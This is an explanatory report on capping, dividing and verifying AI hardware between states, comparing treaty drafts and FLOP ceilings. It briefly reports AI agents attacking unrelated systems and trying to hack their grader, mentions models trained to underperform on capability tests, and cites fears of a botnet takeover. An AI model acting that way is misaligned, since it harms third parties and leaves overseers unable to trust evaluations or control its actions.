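# Limits on AI Hardware Between States: Setting, Dividing and Verifying Them

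## What a limit on AI hardware would be, and where diplomacy stands

A limit on AI hardware would be an agreement between states to cap how much of the equipment used to produce and run AI they hold, or to use it only in permitted ways. No treaty limits AI hardware today, though researchers have drafted several agreements that would. In 2026 the United States and China set up a formal dialogue on the risks of AI, but they have announced nothing about how many chips either may own.

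### Chips, training and data centres

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Most of those calculations are multiplications and additions on very large tables of numbers, and an AI chip does thousands of them at once where an ordinary processor does a few. Engineers call one such operation a FLOP (floating-point operation) and measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Chips are usually compared with the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022 and which runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s. Since companies and states own many different chips, analysts express their total computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined speed.

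AI chips are used for training and inference. In training, developers run enormous amounts of data through a model, and after each batch the software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. In inference, people use the finished model. A large training run needs a cluster, which is thousands of chips linked by very fast connections so that they work as one machine. Inference is easier to split up, because each copy of a model needs only a small group of chips and the copies can run in different buildings. A data centre is the building that houses the chips, along with its power supply and cooling. "Compute" means computing power, and can refer to either the stock of chips or the work they do.

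An example shows how the two senses differ. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates a site that draws 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. If such a site trains one model for 90 days with its chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed, it does 10,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds, or about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A site with a tenth of the chips could do the same work in 900 days, about two and a half years. So a cap on chips is largely a cap on speed. It also limits how many copies of the finished model can run at once, which may matter more in a conflict.

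Armies want AI hardware for what the models can do. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) lists sifting intelligence, recommending targets, supporting commanders' decisions, steering vehicles that find their own targets, and a good deal of office work. Some of these uses have appeared in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East.

Cyberattack belongs on the list too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and that had no bearing on their task. The agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack into the grader that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but a state could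 order such attacks in bulk. If one attempt on a network cost $200 in computing, a million dollars would buy 5,000 attempts, and the number that could run at the same time would depend on how many chips the attacker had. A defence ministry therefore has reason to count chips much as it counts aircraft.

### Why limits would fall on hardware

A government that wanted to restrain AI could try to limit the data, algorithms, skilled people or chips it depends on. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and a finished model is a file that a thief could carry away on a few disks. Chips are easier to track because they are physical objects that leave a factory, travel in crates, and need electricity and cooling to run. An inspector can also record each chip's serial number.

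Chips also come from very few suppliers. The most advanced ones require lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML in the Netherlands builds. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic, the part of the chip that does the arithmetic. The arithmetic stalls unless data arrives fast enough, so manufacturers mount the logic beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States produce. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins the logic and memory. Koopmanschap and Barten, who describe this supply chain, know of no alternative to TSMC's packaging at a similar scale or quality.

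They conclude that states could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre and that, if the tracking failed, states could stop production altogether because only a handful of plants make the chips. They also judge that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because such a plant is too big and complicated.

None of those suppliers is Chinese, so Washington and its partners have been able to use the supply chain to pressure Beijing. That has given Beijing a strong reason to build its own. A hardware agreement would have to cover the Chinese chain too, with inspectors in Chinese plants, because the cooperation of five companies in friendly countries would not be enough.

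The hardware approach has other weaknesses. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing, so a limit that catches every dangerous project this year may miss some in a few years. Koopmanschap and Barten build their whole analysis around this problem. Many chips are also already in private hands. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, based on figures from the research group Epoch AI. The same chips can be used to plan an air strike or answer a student's homework question, so a ceiling on them could do great harm to the civilian economy, which a ceiling on ballistic missiles does not.

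### The rule, the checks and the response

Any arms-control limit has three parts. The rule sets out what the parties may hold or do. Verification is how each party checks that the others are keeping the rule. The response is what the others may do if one party breaks it.

New START, the nuclear treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, had all three. Its rule limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Its checks included data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year. Its response was a joint commission for disputes and, as a last resort, withdrawal on three months' notice. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation. Moscow said it would keep to the warhead limit but stopped supplying the data Washington needed to verify that. The limit stayed in place for a while, but it was worth much less without the checks.

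For AI hardware, the rule would probably be a ceiling on the amount of hardware or computing allowed, though existing drafts differ a good deal over where to set it. The checks might include a register of chips, inspectors in data centres and devices that record what the chips are doing. The response to a violation might begin with a demand for an explanation and end with the other parties being released from the limit.

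The three parts have to work on compatible timescales. If an agreement forbids the 90-day training run in the example above, inspectors who visit every six months could arrive after the model has been finished and copied. Arms controllers call this danger "breakout", meaning that a state leaves or breaks the agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before the others can respond. Much of the technical work on AI agreements is meant to make the checks faster than breakout.

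Export controls differ from a limit between states, though both act on the same chips. The United States decides which chips Chinese buyers may have, without seeking China's consent or accepting a ceiling on its own stock in return. In November 2026, the most advanced chip that China could buy under American licence was Nvidia's H200.

### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by December 2026

The two governments' one relevant commitment from before the Trump administration came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

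The hotline came in September. Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and American officials proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that bear on national security. As the visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the presidents had parted without a formal AI agreement. Each government then issued its own announcement. The American one is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council issued the Chinese one a day later. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

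The American and Chinese announcements match closely. Both governments announced a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The visible difference is that the White House wrote of "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's name for AI in general, while Beijing kept to "AI".

Neither passage defines an incident. In mid-November, when the talks were about to fall due, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computer systems by mistake, Washington could call that an incident and use the channel, or call it a private matter for the company's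 lawyers, without breaching anything the two governments have published.

The second understanding dates from 19 November, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the two sides' accounts of it match less closely. The American version comes from a television interview Bessent gave the next day, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said both that humans would always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI would not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second version is much narrower, since a drone that chooses its own target in a skirmish would break the first but quite possibly comply with the second.

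In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it always under human control. The account does not mention military decisions, and it presents the sentence on human control as Xi's own remark, not as something the two men agreed. The two accounts may well describe the same conversation, but China has not committed itself in its published text to what Bessent announced. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, added a week later that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

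Neither the hotline nor the Shenzhen understanding covers hardware. Both leave each country free to buy, build and rent as many chips as it can and to train whatever it likes on them. Lonergan says the September measures are not arms control because they restrain neither country's AI development, leave the balance of power unchanged, and include no verification or enforcement. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and may keep an accident from turning into a war. The September measures have none of the three parts of a limit. The Shenzhen understanding has perhaps part of a rule, which would be very hard to check because an outsider cannot see whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely clicked to approve it.

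The two countries' disagreement over hardware itself was growing. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) listed AI chips and export controls among the big disputes still open after the meeting. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its controls again, extending them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

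### Whether to seek a deal at all

Among people who take the risks of advanced AI seriously there is no agreement that a hardware deal with China is the right aim.

Amodei wants to slow down without one, and he gives two reasons for slowing. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since the summer of 2026, because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is the incident with OpenAI and Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks today's models are advanced enough to teach researchers how such faults arise, so even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger.

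His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Then companies and governments in democracies would agree on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, taking into account how hard compliance is to verify. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he welcomes the hotline but insists that the United States not loosen export controls during talks. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not get ahead, that the benefits are large, and that careful developers can build AI safely.

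In Amodei's argument, the export controls limit China's chip supply, which protects the American lead and so allows American companies to take their time. His scheme therefore needs no ceiling on American hardware and offers China no relief from the controls. It is not obvious what China would get for cooperating, apart from a safer world.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and proposes policy, replied the day after the second essay appeared. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but disputes its arithmetic. Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. If the United States slowed down alone for that long, China would overtake it. A long enough slowdown therefore has to include China, which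 means a negotiated deal.

The group used its forecasting model to estimate how much domestic measures could delay more capable AI. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days in which developers may not use a markedly stronger model to help build the next one. By the group's median estimate, this would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's own experiment with a 14-day wait, if the company kept it up throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. The model's ranges are very wide, and the people who built it already favoured a longer slowdown. But the estimates would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more for a 60- to 90-day waiting period to cause a delay of "many years".

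Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down. The pause is the risky part of the plan because China could use the months of talks to catch up, and the United States would then return to racing with a smaller lead.

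People who oppose limits altogether start from that risk. Trump has stated their premise as "whoever wins AI wins", and The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that he resisted curbs in September while Xi urged safeguards. According to AsiaOne, Bessent made a defensive version of the argument, saying that American laboratories have to keep their technological lead because it is the best protection against dangerous Chinese models already being used for cyberattacks.

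The case against a limit is that the United States is ahead in chips, so a ceiling low enough to matter would constrain it first and most. In exchange, it would get a promise from a rival with strong reasons to cheat, and it would learn of the cheating late. Export controls, meanwhile, slow China down without slowing the United States. Bessent thinks that China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind", so on this view a limit would give up a lasting advantage.

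One answer is that a country can be years behind in chips but much closer in models. Another comes from Bessent's remark in the same interview that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to build their own supply. If they succeed, the controls will lose their effect, and Washington will lose the main concession it could offer in a negotiation, which is to relax them. On that view, the time to bargain is while the lead is large. But a ceiling that froze today's stocks would keep China in second place, which gives Beijing a reason to wait until it has caught up or to demand a larger share than it now holds. Xi's public position is friendlier. Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026) reports him acknowledging that the two countries compete in AI and saying that they have even more reason to cooperate. That statement commits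 him to little, since nobody has yet proposed a specific limit to him.

The outcome of the dispute depends a good deal on how long it takes to make advanced AI safe, which nobody knows. Amodei hopes a year or two would achieve much, while Lifland expects the work to need many years. The outcome also depends on whether the checks could work, which has received some technical analysis. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that present methods, with shutdown as a last resort, could police the chips in declared data centres and the output of known factories. They are much less confident about finding data centres that a state has hidden, especially small ones. They do not cover law, commerce or sovereignty, which an American senator or a Chinese general would probably raise first.

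## Choosing what to count and where to set the ceiling

A limit on how much AI hardware a state owns is fairly easy to check because inspectors can count the hardware. A limit on how the hardware is used addresses the dangers more directly, but it is harder to check because inspectors must find out what the chips have computed, and a rack of chips looks much the same whatever it is doing.

### Units for the hardware itself

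The simplest unit to count is the chip. Chips have serial numbers, so a government could give its rival a list to check against the chips in a building. But chips improve. Under a limit of one million chips, a state could replace all of them with models three times as fast and triple its computing power without breaking the rule. Negotiators faced a similar problem with battleships, which is why the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited tonnage and guns.

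A limit can count the combined speed of a state's chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines the H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on less precise 8-bit numbers, so two delegations could argue over which speed to count. The paper multiplies the speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits, which gives about 15,800 in either format. American export controls use the same measure, called "total processing performance".

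A measure of speed leaves out memory and the connections between chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, considered counting both, since a chip that has to wait for data runs well below its nominal speed. They concluded that such measures are too complicated and variable to trigger a limit and would serve better as secondary checks. That is probably right for a text that two suspicious delegations have to agree on. But a ceiling on speed would undercount chips with modest arithmetic speed and a lot of fast memory, which can be very good at inference.

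A limit on the size of a connected cluster targets large training runs and does not affect small owners, but "connected" is hard to define. Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on one job. To check this, an inspector has to examine the cabling as well as the chips.

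*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), describes a blunter version in which each chip can exchange data only with a fixed set of others. This would make large models slower and more expensive to train, and inspectors would learn almost nothing about the owner's work. But it would also hamper harmless projects that need many chips, and Harack and colleagues doubt that such a blunt measure could ever amount to a complete ban.

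Outsiders can estimate electric power use from satellite pictures of the cooling equipment or from a utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s comes to one kilowatt per chip. But newer chips do more work per kilowatt, so a fixed power ceiling would allow more computing every year. Smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw a large, steady load. Power is therefore more useful for checking a declared number of chips than as the unit a treaty limits.

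Capping factory output limits the total number of chips only slowly. If chips last five years and factories make four million a year, the world's stock settles at 20 million, roughly its present size. The few plants that make AI chips would be easy to monitor. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows a yearly production cap high enough to replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but too low for a state to build up a reserve and then leave the agreement. However, a production cap does not cover chips already installed, and owners could get round it for a while by running old chips longer.

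### Units for what the hardware does

Most of the existing drafts limit the FLOP in one training run. How long a run takes follows from a simple formula:

time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of its top speed that a chip achieves. With a top speed of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s and reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days. Sixteen H100s need about five years. Scher and colleagues calculate two years for the same 16 chips because they assume 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation.

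A limit on training FLOP restricts the development of powerful new models but leaves hospitals and offices free to run existing ones. The same limit applies to everyone, so it doesn't have to be divided among states. However, it doesn't restrict what people do with finished models, including how many copies they run and how long each copy works on a problem. It is also hard to verify, because the evidence is in the developer's records rather than in the physical data center.

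Developers could also try to split a run by stopping at 9 × 10^23 FLOP, declaring the model finished and then starting again. Scher and colleagues therefore set a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which includes any training after a model's main run and all further training of models that predate the treaty. As drafted, this limit applies to each run, so a developer might propose ten consecutive runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP. Each would still need the inspectors' approval, which the draft requires above 10^22 FLOP. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) describes a tighter rule that would give each developer a FLOP budget for a fixed period, regardless of the number of runs.

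The newest candidate is the share of its computing that a developer may use to build stronger models. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that American companies devote at least 70 per cent to serving outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for improving their models. Auditors with the same access as employees would check the share used to serve customers. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research, so that any company that used this share to make its models stronger would also help its competitors. They would also have to promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' conversations, since either would allow computing used to serve customers to contribute to model development.

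This rule covers the thousands of experiments behind a new model, which a limit on single runs misses. It does not limit scale, because a company that doubled its chips would double its allowance. Five per cent of a million H100s is 50,000, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 14 hours. The rule also suits a business with paying customers much better than an army, which has none. The AI Futures Project wrote it as domestic regulation and thinks an international version would look broadly similar, though the US and China would find it harder to agree on auditors. Without advance preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its chips for a time.

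### Four ceilings and why they differ

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the figures in four drafts: those by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, April 2025).

| Draft | Bans training above | Licenses or monitors training above | Bans speeds above | Licenses or monitors speeds above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
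| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | no figure | 16 H100s, about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is less definite than it looks. They want a system that can halt training above some threshold, but they mention 10^25 FLOP only as an example of an initial ceiling, and they attach "higher scrutiny" to it.

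The highest ban thresholds are a thousand times the lowest, mainly because the drafters want to prevent different things. Aguirre's cap is meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He would manage the powerful systems below it with strict liability and safety rules, and he concedes that only a quite low cap would prevent AI capable of disrupting civilisation. Scher and colleagues want to stop much earlier. They argue that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and that setting the ceiling too high could be a fatal mistake, so they chose one slightly below the leading models of August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and 50 to 100 existing models had passed 10^24.

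The proposals also leave different amounts of room for progress. *Taking control* (2023) proposed a global cap of 10^24 FLOP, which it described as "around the size of ChatGPT". Scher and colleagues chose the same number two years later, when developers could train a much better model with that much compute. They cite an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, the thousandfold gap between the lowest ceiling (10^24) and the highest (10^27) equals a little over six years of progress, since 3^6.3 is about 1,000. A 10^24 ban that started in 2025 would by about 2032 permit models as capable as those a 10^27 ban permitted at the start.

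Miotti and colleagues' speed limit narrows the gap in practice. Hardware running at 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s, would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40 per cent utilisation, and would need nearly eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's speed limit is instead meant to restrict how fast a finished AI system may run.

### The Scher draft as a treaty text

The proposal by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, has fifteen articles and a commentary. They expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. The parties promise in Article I not to build superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors cannot test for this, so Article II also treats any unauthorised training beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

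Suppose a company in Shenzhen wants to train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP on 2,000 H100s. By the formula, the run would take about a week. Because the cluster exceeds 16 H100s, Article V requires it to be at a declared site, listed on a register that China must complete within 120 days of joining and update every 90 days. Because the run exceeds 10^22 FLOP, Article IV requires China to report it in advance, with all the code, all the data and an estimate of the FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list, and each must consent in writing. This paperwork would surely take longer than the training. A technical body may also ask for copies of the partly trained model, and may order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

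A company could not train a model using 2 × 10^24 FLOP unless the technical body had made an exception for its field, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. A university group with 12 H100s could spend 12 days on a run of 5 × 10^21 FLOP without telling anyone.

If the company wanted more chips, Article VI would have inspectors follow them from the factory to the declared site. Parties may normally sell chips to each other but not to outsiders, and they need the governing council's consent to sell chipmaking equipment, even to each other. Under Article VII, inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use help show what the chips are doing. If the technical body cannot be sure enough that the chips are doing only permitted work, the owner must switch them off. Articles VIII and IX restrict research. Article X protects whistleblowers and allows up to 20 inspections of suspected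 sites in each country per year, with access within 24 hours.

A party accused of cheating has five days to explain itself under Article XI. Article XII permits sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes to stop anyone, including states that never joined, from developing superintelligence. The technical body tests new models under Article XIII to see whether the limits need changing, and Article XIV provides for amendments and a review every three years. A state that wants to leave must give a year's notice under Article XV, and during that year it must give up or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

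The governing council in Article III has two members, the United States and China. It acts only when both agree, and either can veto the technical body. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It had the same FLOP limits but created a new international agency and a 15-member council, with permanent seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Under that version, a training report counted as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days. In the later draft, each country must approve every monitored run in the other, and Article IV doesn't specify when an inspector may refuse. A Chinese inspector could hold up an American company's work over an unrelated tariff dispute, and the American inspector in Shenzhen could retaliate, though perhaps that threat would keep both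 reasonable.

### Why a fixed ceiling weakens

If the FLOP needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a dangerous model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today will take about 10^22 in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s, a number the Scher draft leaves unmonitored, could then train it in 18 days. A ceiling kept at 10^24 FLOP would no longer prevent anyone from training it.

Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the necessary computing by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A few more such inventions could make a ceiling useless before the parties met to discuss it. Aguirre also accepts the objection, noting that as chips get faster, a speed limit would cover ever smaller clusters, and eventually single processors, and that the amount of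 computing might one day become largely irrelevant.

Developers could also evade the ceiling by spreading a training run over many small sites. Large runs have needed very fast links between chips, which kept them in one place. If developers learned to train over ordinary connections with half the efficiency, a hundred sites with 15 H100s each, just below the Scher limit, would reach 10^24 FLOP in 39 days. The draft forbids this, because chips that work on the same job count as one cluster, but inspectors would first have to find the sites, each small enough to fit in a back room. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that training over many sites will lose almost no efficiency, and they conclude that checks must cover small data centres too.

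### A falling ceiling and limits on research

The parties could respond by lowering the ceiling on a schedule. To keep up with progress at the estimated rate, they would have to cut it each year to a third of its previous level. They could write the schedule into the treaty at the start to avoid renegotiating it every year. But the limit on unmonitored clusters would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years, and then to the level of consumer machines. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and say it would be wrong to try.

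Al Ramiah and colleagues propose an expert panel that would track results on a broad set of capability tests and lower the ceiling when a new model matched an older one with less computing. If a score that once took 10^24 FLOP now took 4 × 10^23, the panel might cut the ceiling by 60 per cent. They point to the European Union, where the Commission can update the AI Act's FLOP threshold without full parliamentary approval. Two rival powers are unlikely to give a panel that much freedom. In the Scher draft, the head of the technical body can lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it. A government whose laboratories had just found the more efficient method would have good reason to refuse approval.

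Scher and colleagues prefer to slow progress by restricting research. Article VIII of their proposal restricts research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, that lets developers train across scattered sites, or that improves AI chips. It does not restrict narrow applications such as drug discovery. They say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative, because a cap on chips alone would still let developers advance through better algorithms.

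Some evidence supports that worry. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* counts how many innovations in a catalogue of past ones fall below various caps on computing. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, such research needs more and more computing. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation that uses a noticeable amount of computing will take about 10^24 FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A cap at those levels might then slow research somewhat.

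Governments would have to police a ban mainly by monitoring people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. Governments could interview these researchers, track their employment and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. This system would be weak against a secret team of ten, as the drafters more or less concede.

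In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could not contribute much to building superintelligence, but AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. Inspectors learn less from counting researchers when each one can direct hundreds of AI agents, so a research ban would have to cover inference as well as people.

### Limits on measured capability

Computing is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for danger, so a limit on capability would be more direct. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer one, but they chose FLOP because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. By the time test results are available, the model exists and someone may have copied it. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for known dangers miss unknown ones.

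The AI Futures Project would use capability scores to adjust its other limits. It suggests a measure like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, with some of the tests kept private. A developer could still train a model to do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could usually detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears. It also proposes letting companies use a model for AI research only if its training finished at least nine months earlier. This rule doesn't require scoring the model, but auditors would have to judge which of its tasks count as AI research.

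An agreement could also limit perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Testers show the model a passage, note the probability *p* it gave to each word that actually came next, and calculate

perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would be a minimum allowed perplexity.

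The measure is attractive for a treaty because it is a single number, it is easy to calculate, and developers can forecast it fairly well from the size of a planned run, which they cannot do for hacking skill. But it can miss abilities that come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text.

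Capability tests would raise further problems between governments. The two sides would need test passages that neither had trained on, in languages that favoured neither. More importantly, a state has to submit a model before anyone can test it, and a military laboratory would not submit a secret one. The parties could use capability scores to decide when to lower a ceiling on computing, but inspectors would still have to track the chips to know which models exist.

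### Civil and military uses of the same chips

The same chips do civil and military work, so none of the units above separates the two. If a rule exempted either use, every owner would be tempted to claim the exemption. The Scher draft therefore covers military data centres, but Article VII allows less intrusive checks at sensitive ones, with more automated equipment and fewer foreign visitors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other parties may find this unfair.

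Limits on AI inside weapons are much harder to check than limits on data-centre computing. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They rated verification for AI-enabled weapons "very limited" at the time and expected it to be only "limited" after the same effort.

For example, a drone's owner might let an inspector confirm that the onboard AI has no connection to the trigger, but the inspection would reveal a good deal about the rest of the weapon, and a computer elsewhere could still send the signal to fire. The owner might instead show that the drone's processor is too weak for full autonomy, or that the drone carries an approved model. But a technician could replace the approved model as soon as the inspector left. Harack and colleagues discuss ways to lock a model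 to a device, but regard them as speculative.

An agreement could try to limit drones by restricting the data centres where developers train their models, but a ceiling designed to stop superintelligence would probably be too high to affect that training. If a targeting model took 10^21 FLOP, 16 H100s could train it in under two days, and the training run would be far below any limit in the four drafts. The Scher draft also leaves room for exceptions for self-driving vehicles, whose software can be adapted to steer armoured vehicles.

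A FLOP ceiling would also do little about military uses that depend on how many chips a state has. Under the Scher draft, a state could keep millions of monitored chips and run existing models on them for permitted purposes. If it later left the agreement, or deceived the inspectors about what the models were doing, it could use all those chips for cyberattacks or intelligence work without training anything. A government that fears this needs a ceiling on the total stock of chips, measured in H100-equivalents, alongside any limit on training. Such a ceiling would also restrict the civilian economy, and the parties would have to decide how many chips each of them may have, whereas a limit on training runs can be the same for everyone by default.

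## Dividing the ceiling between rivals

States that accept a ceiling on their total stock of chips have to divide it, and every rule for dividing it favours somebody. The rules are easier to compare in an invented case where State A holds 10 million H100-equivalents, State B holds 1 million, and nobody else has enough chips to matter. This gap is close to some recent estimates of the one between the United States and China.

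### Six rules for two states

The table shows each side's holdings, in millions of H100-equivalents, if both build as much as the rule permits and no chips wear out.

| Rule | State A | State B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze present holdings | 10 | 1 | 10:1 |
| Cut both by 30 per cent | 7 | 0.7 | 10:1 |
| Equal quotas of 4 million | 4 | 4 | 1:1 |
| Split 8 million at 5:3 | 5 | 3 | 1.7:1 |
| Each adds 1 million a year, after five years | 15 | 6 | 2.5:1 |
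| Shares converge, after five years | 7.5 | 3.5 | 2.1:1 |

State A would argue for a freeze, which would preserve its lead without requiring it to give up any chips. State B would normally refuse, but it might accept if it expected to fall further behind. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's biggest chip company, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. A freeze also needs a starting date, and both states would rush to install chips before it.

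Equal percentage cuts look fairer because both sides give something up. A loses 3 million chips and B loses 300,000, so the gap narrows from 9 million to 6.3 million while the ratio stays the same. The cut may still hurt B more, because B has much less computing to spare after meeting the fixed needs of its hospitals, tax offices and air defences.

B would prefer equal quotas, on the principle that sovereign states are equals. Their effect depends heavily on the level. At 4 million chips each, A would have to scrap 6 million. At 10 million each, A would scrap nothing and B would be allowed to add 9 million. That could take B many years, and in the meantime the limit would constrain only A.

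With a fixed ratio, negotiators can choose any split that both sides accept. A 5:3 split of 8 million chips would require A to scrap 5 million, worth $150 billion at an assumed $30,000 each, while B could add 2 million. The US Congress seems very unlikely to agree to that without very large concessions elsewhere.

Letting both states add the same number of chips each year avoids the scrapping. After five years, A's government could tell its voters that it was still 9 million chips ahead, and B's could say that it had cut the ratio from 10:1 to 2.5:1. Both claims would be true, which makes this rule attractive to diplomats.

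Under converging shares, the parties start from what they hold and move towards an agreed split on a schedule. In the table, the total stays at 11 million and half a million passes from A's allowance to B's each year, so the two would be equal after nine years. B gets a date for parity, while A keeps a lead for nine years, which may be enough for A if it believes those years are the dangerous ones. But A has less reason to stay in the agreement as its lead shrinks, so the schedule might have to stop at about 2:1.

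### What happens as chips age

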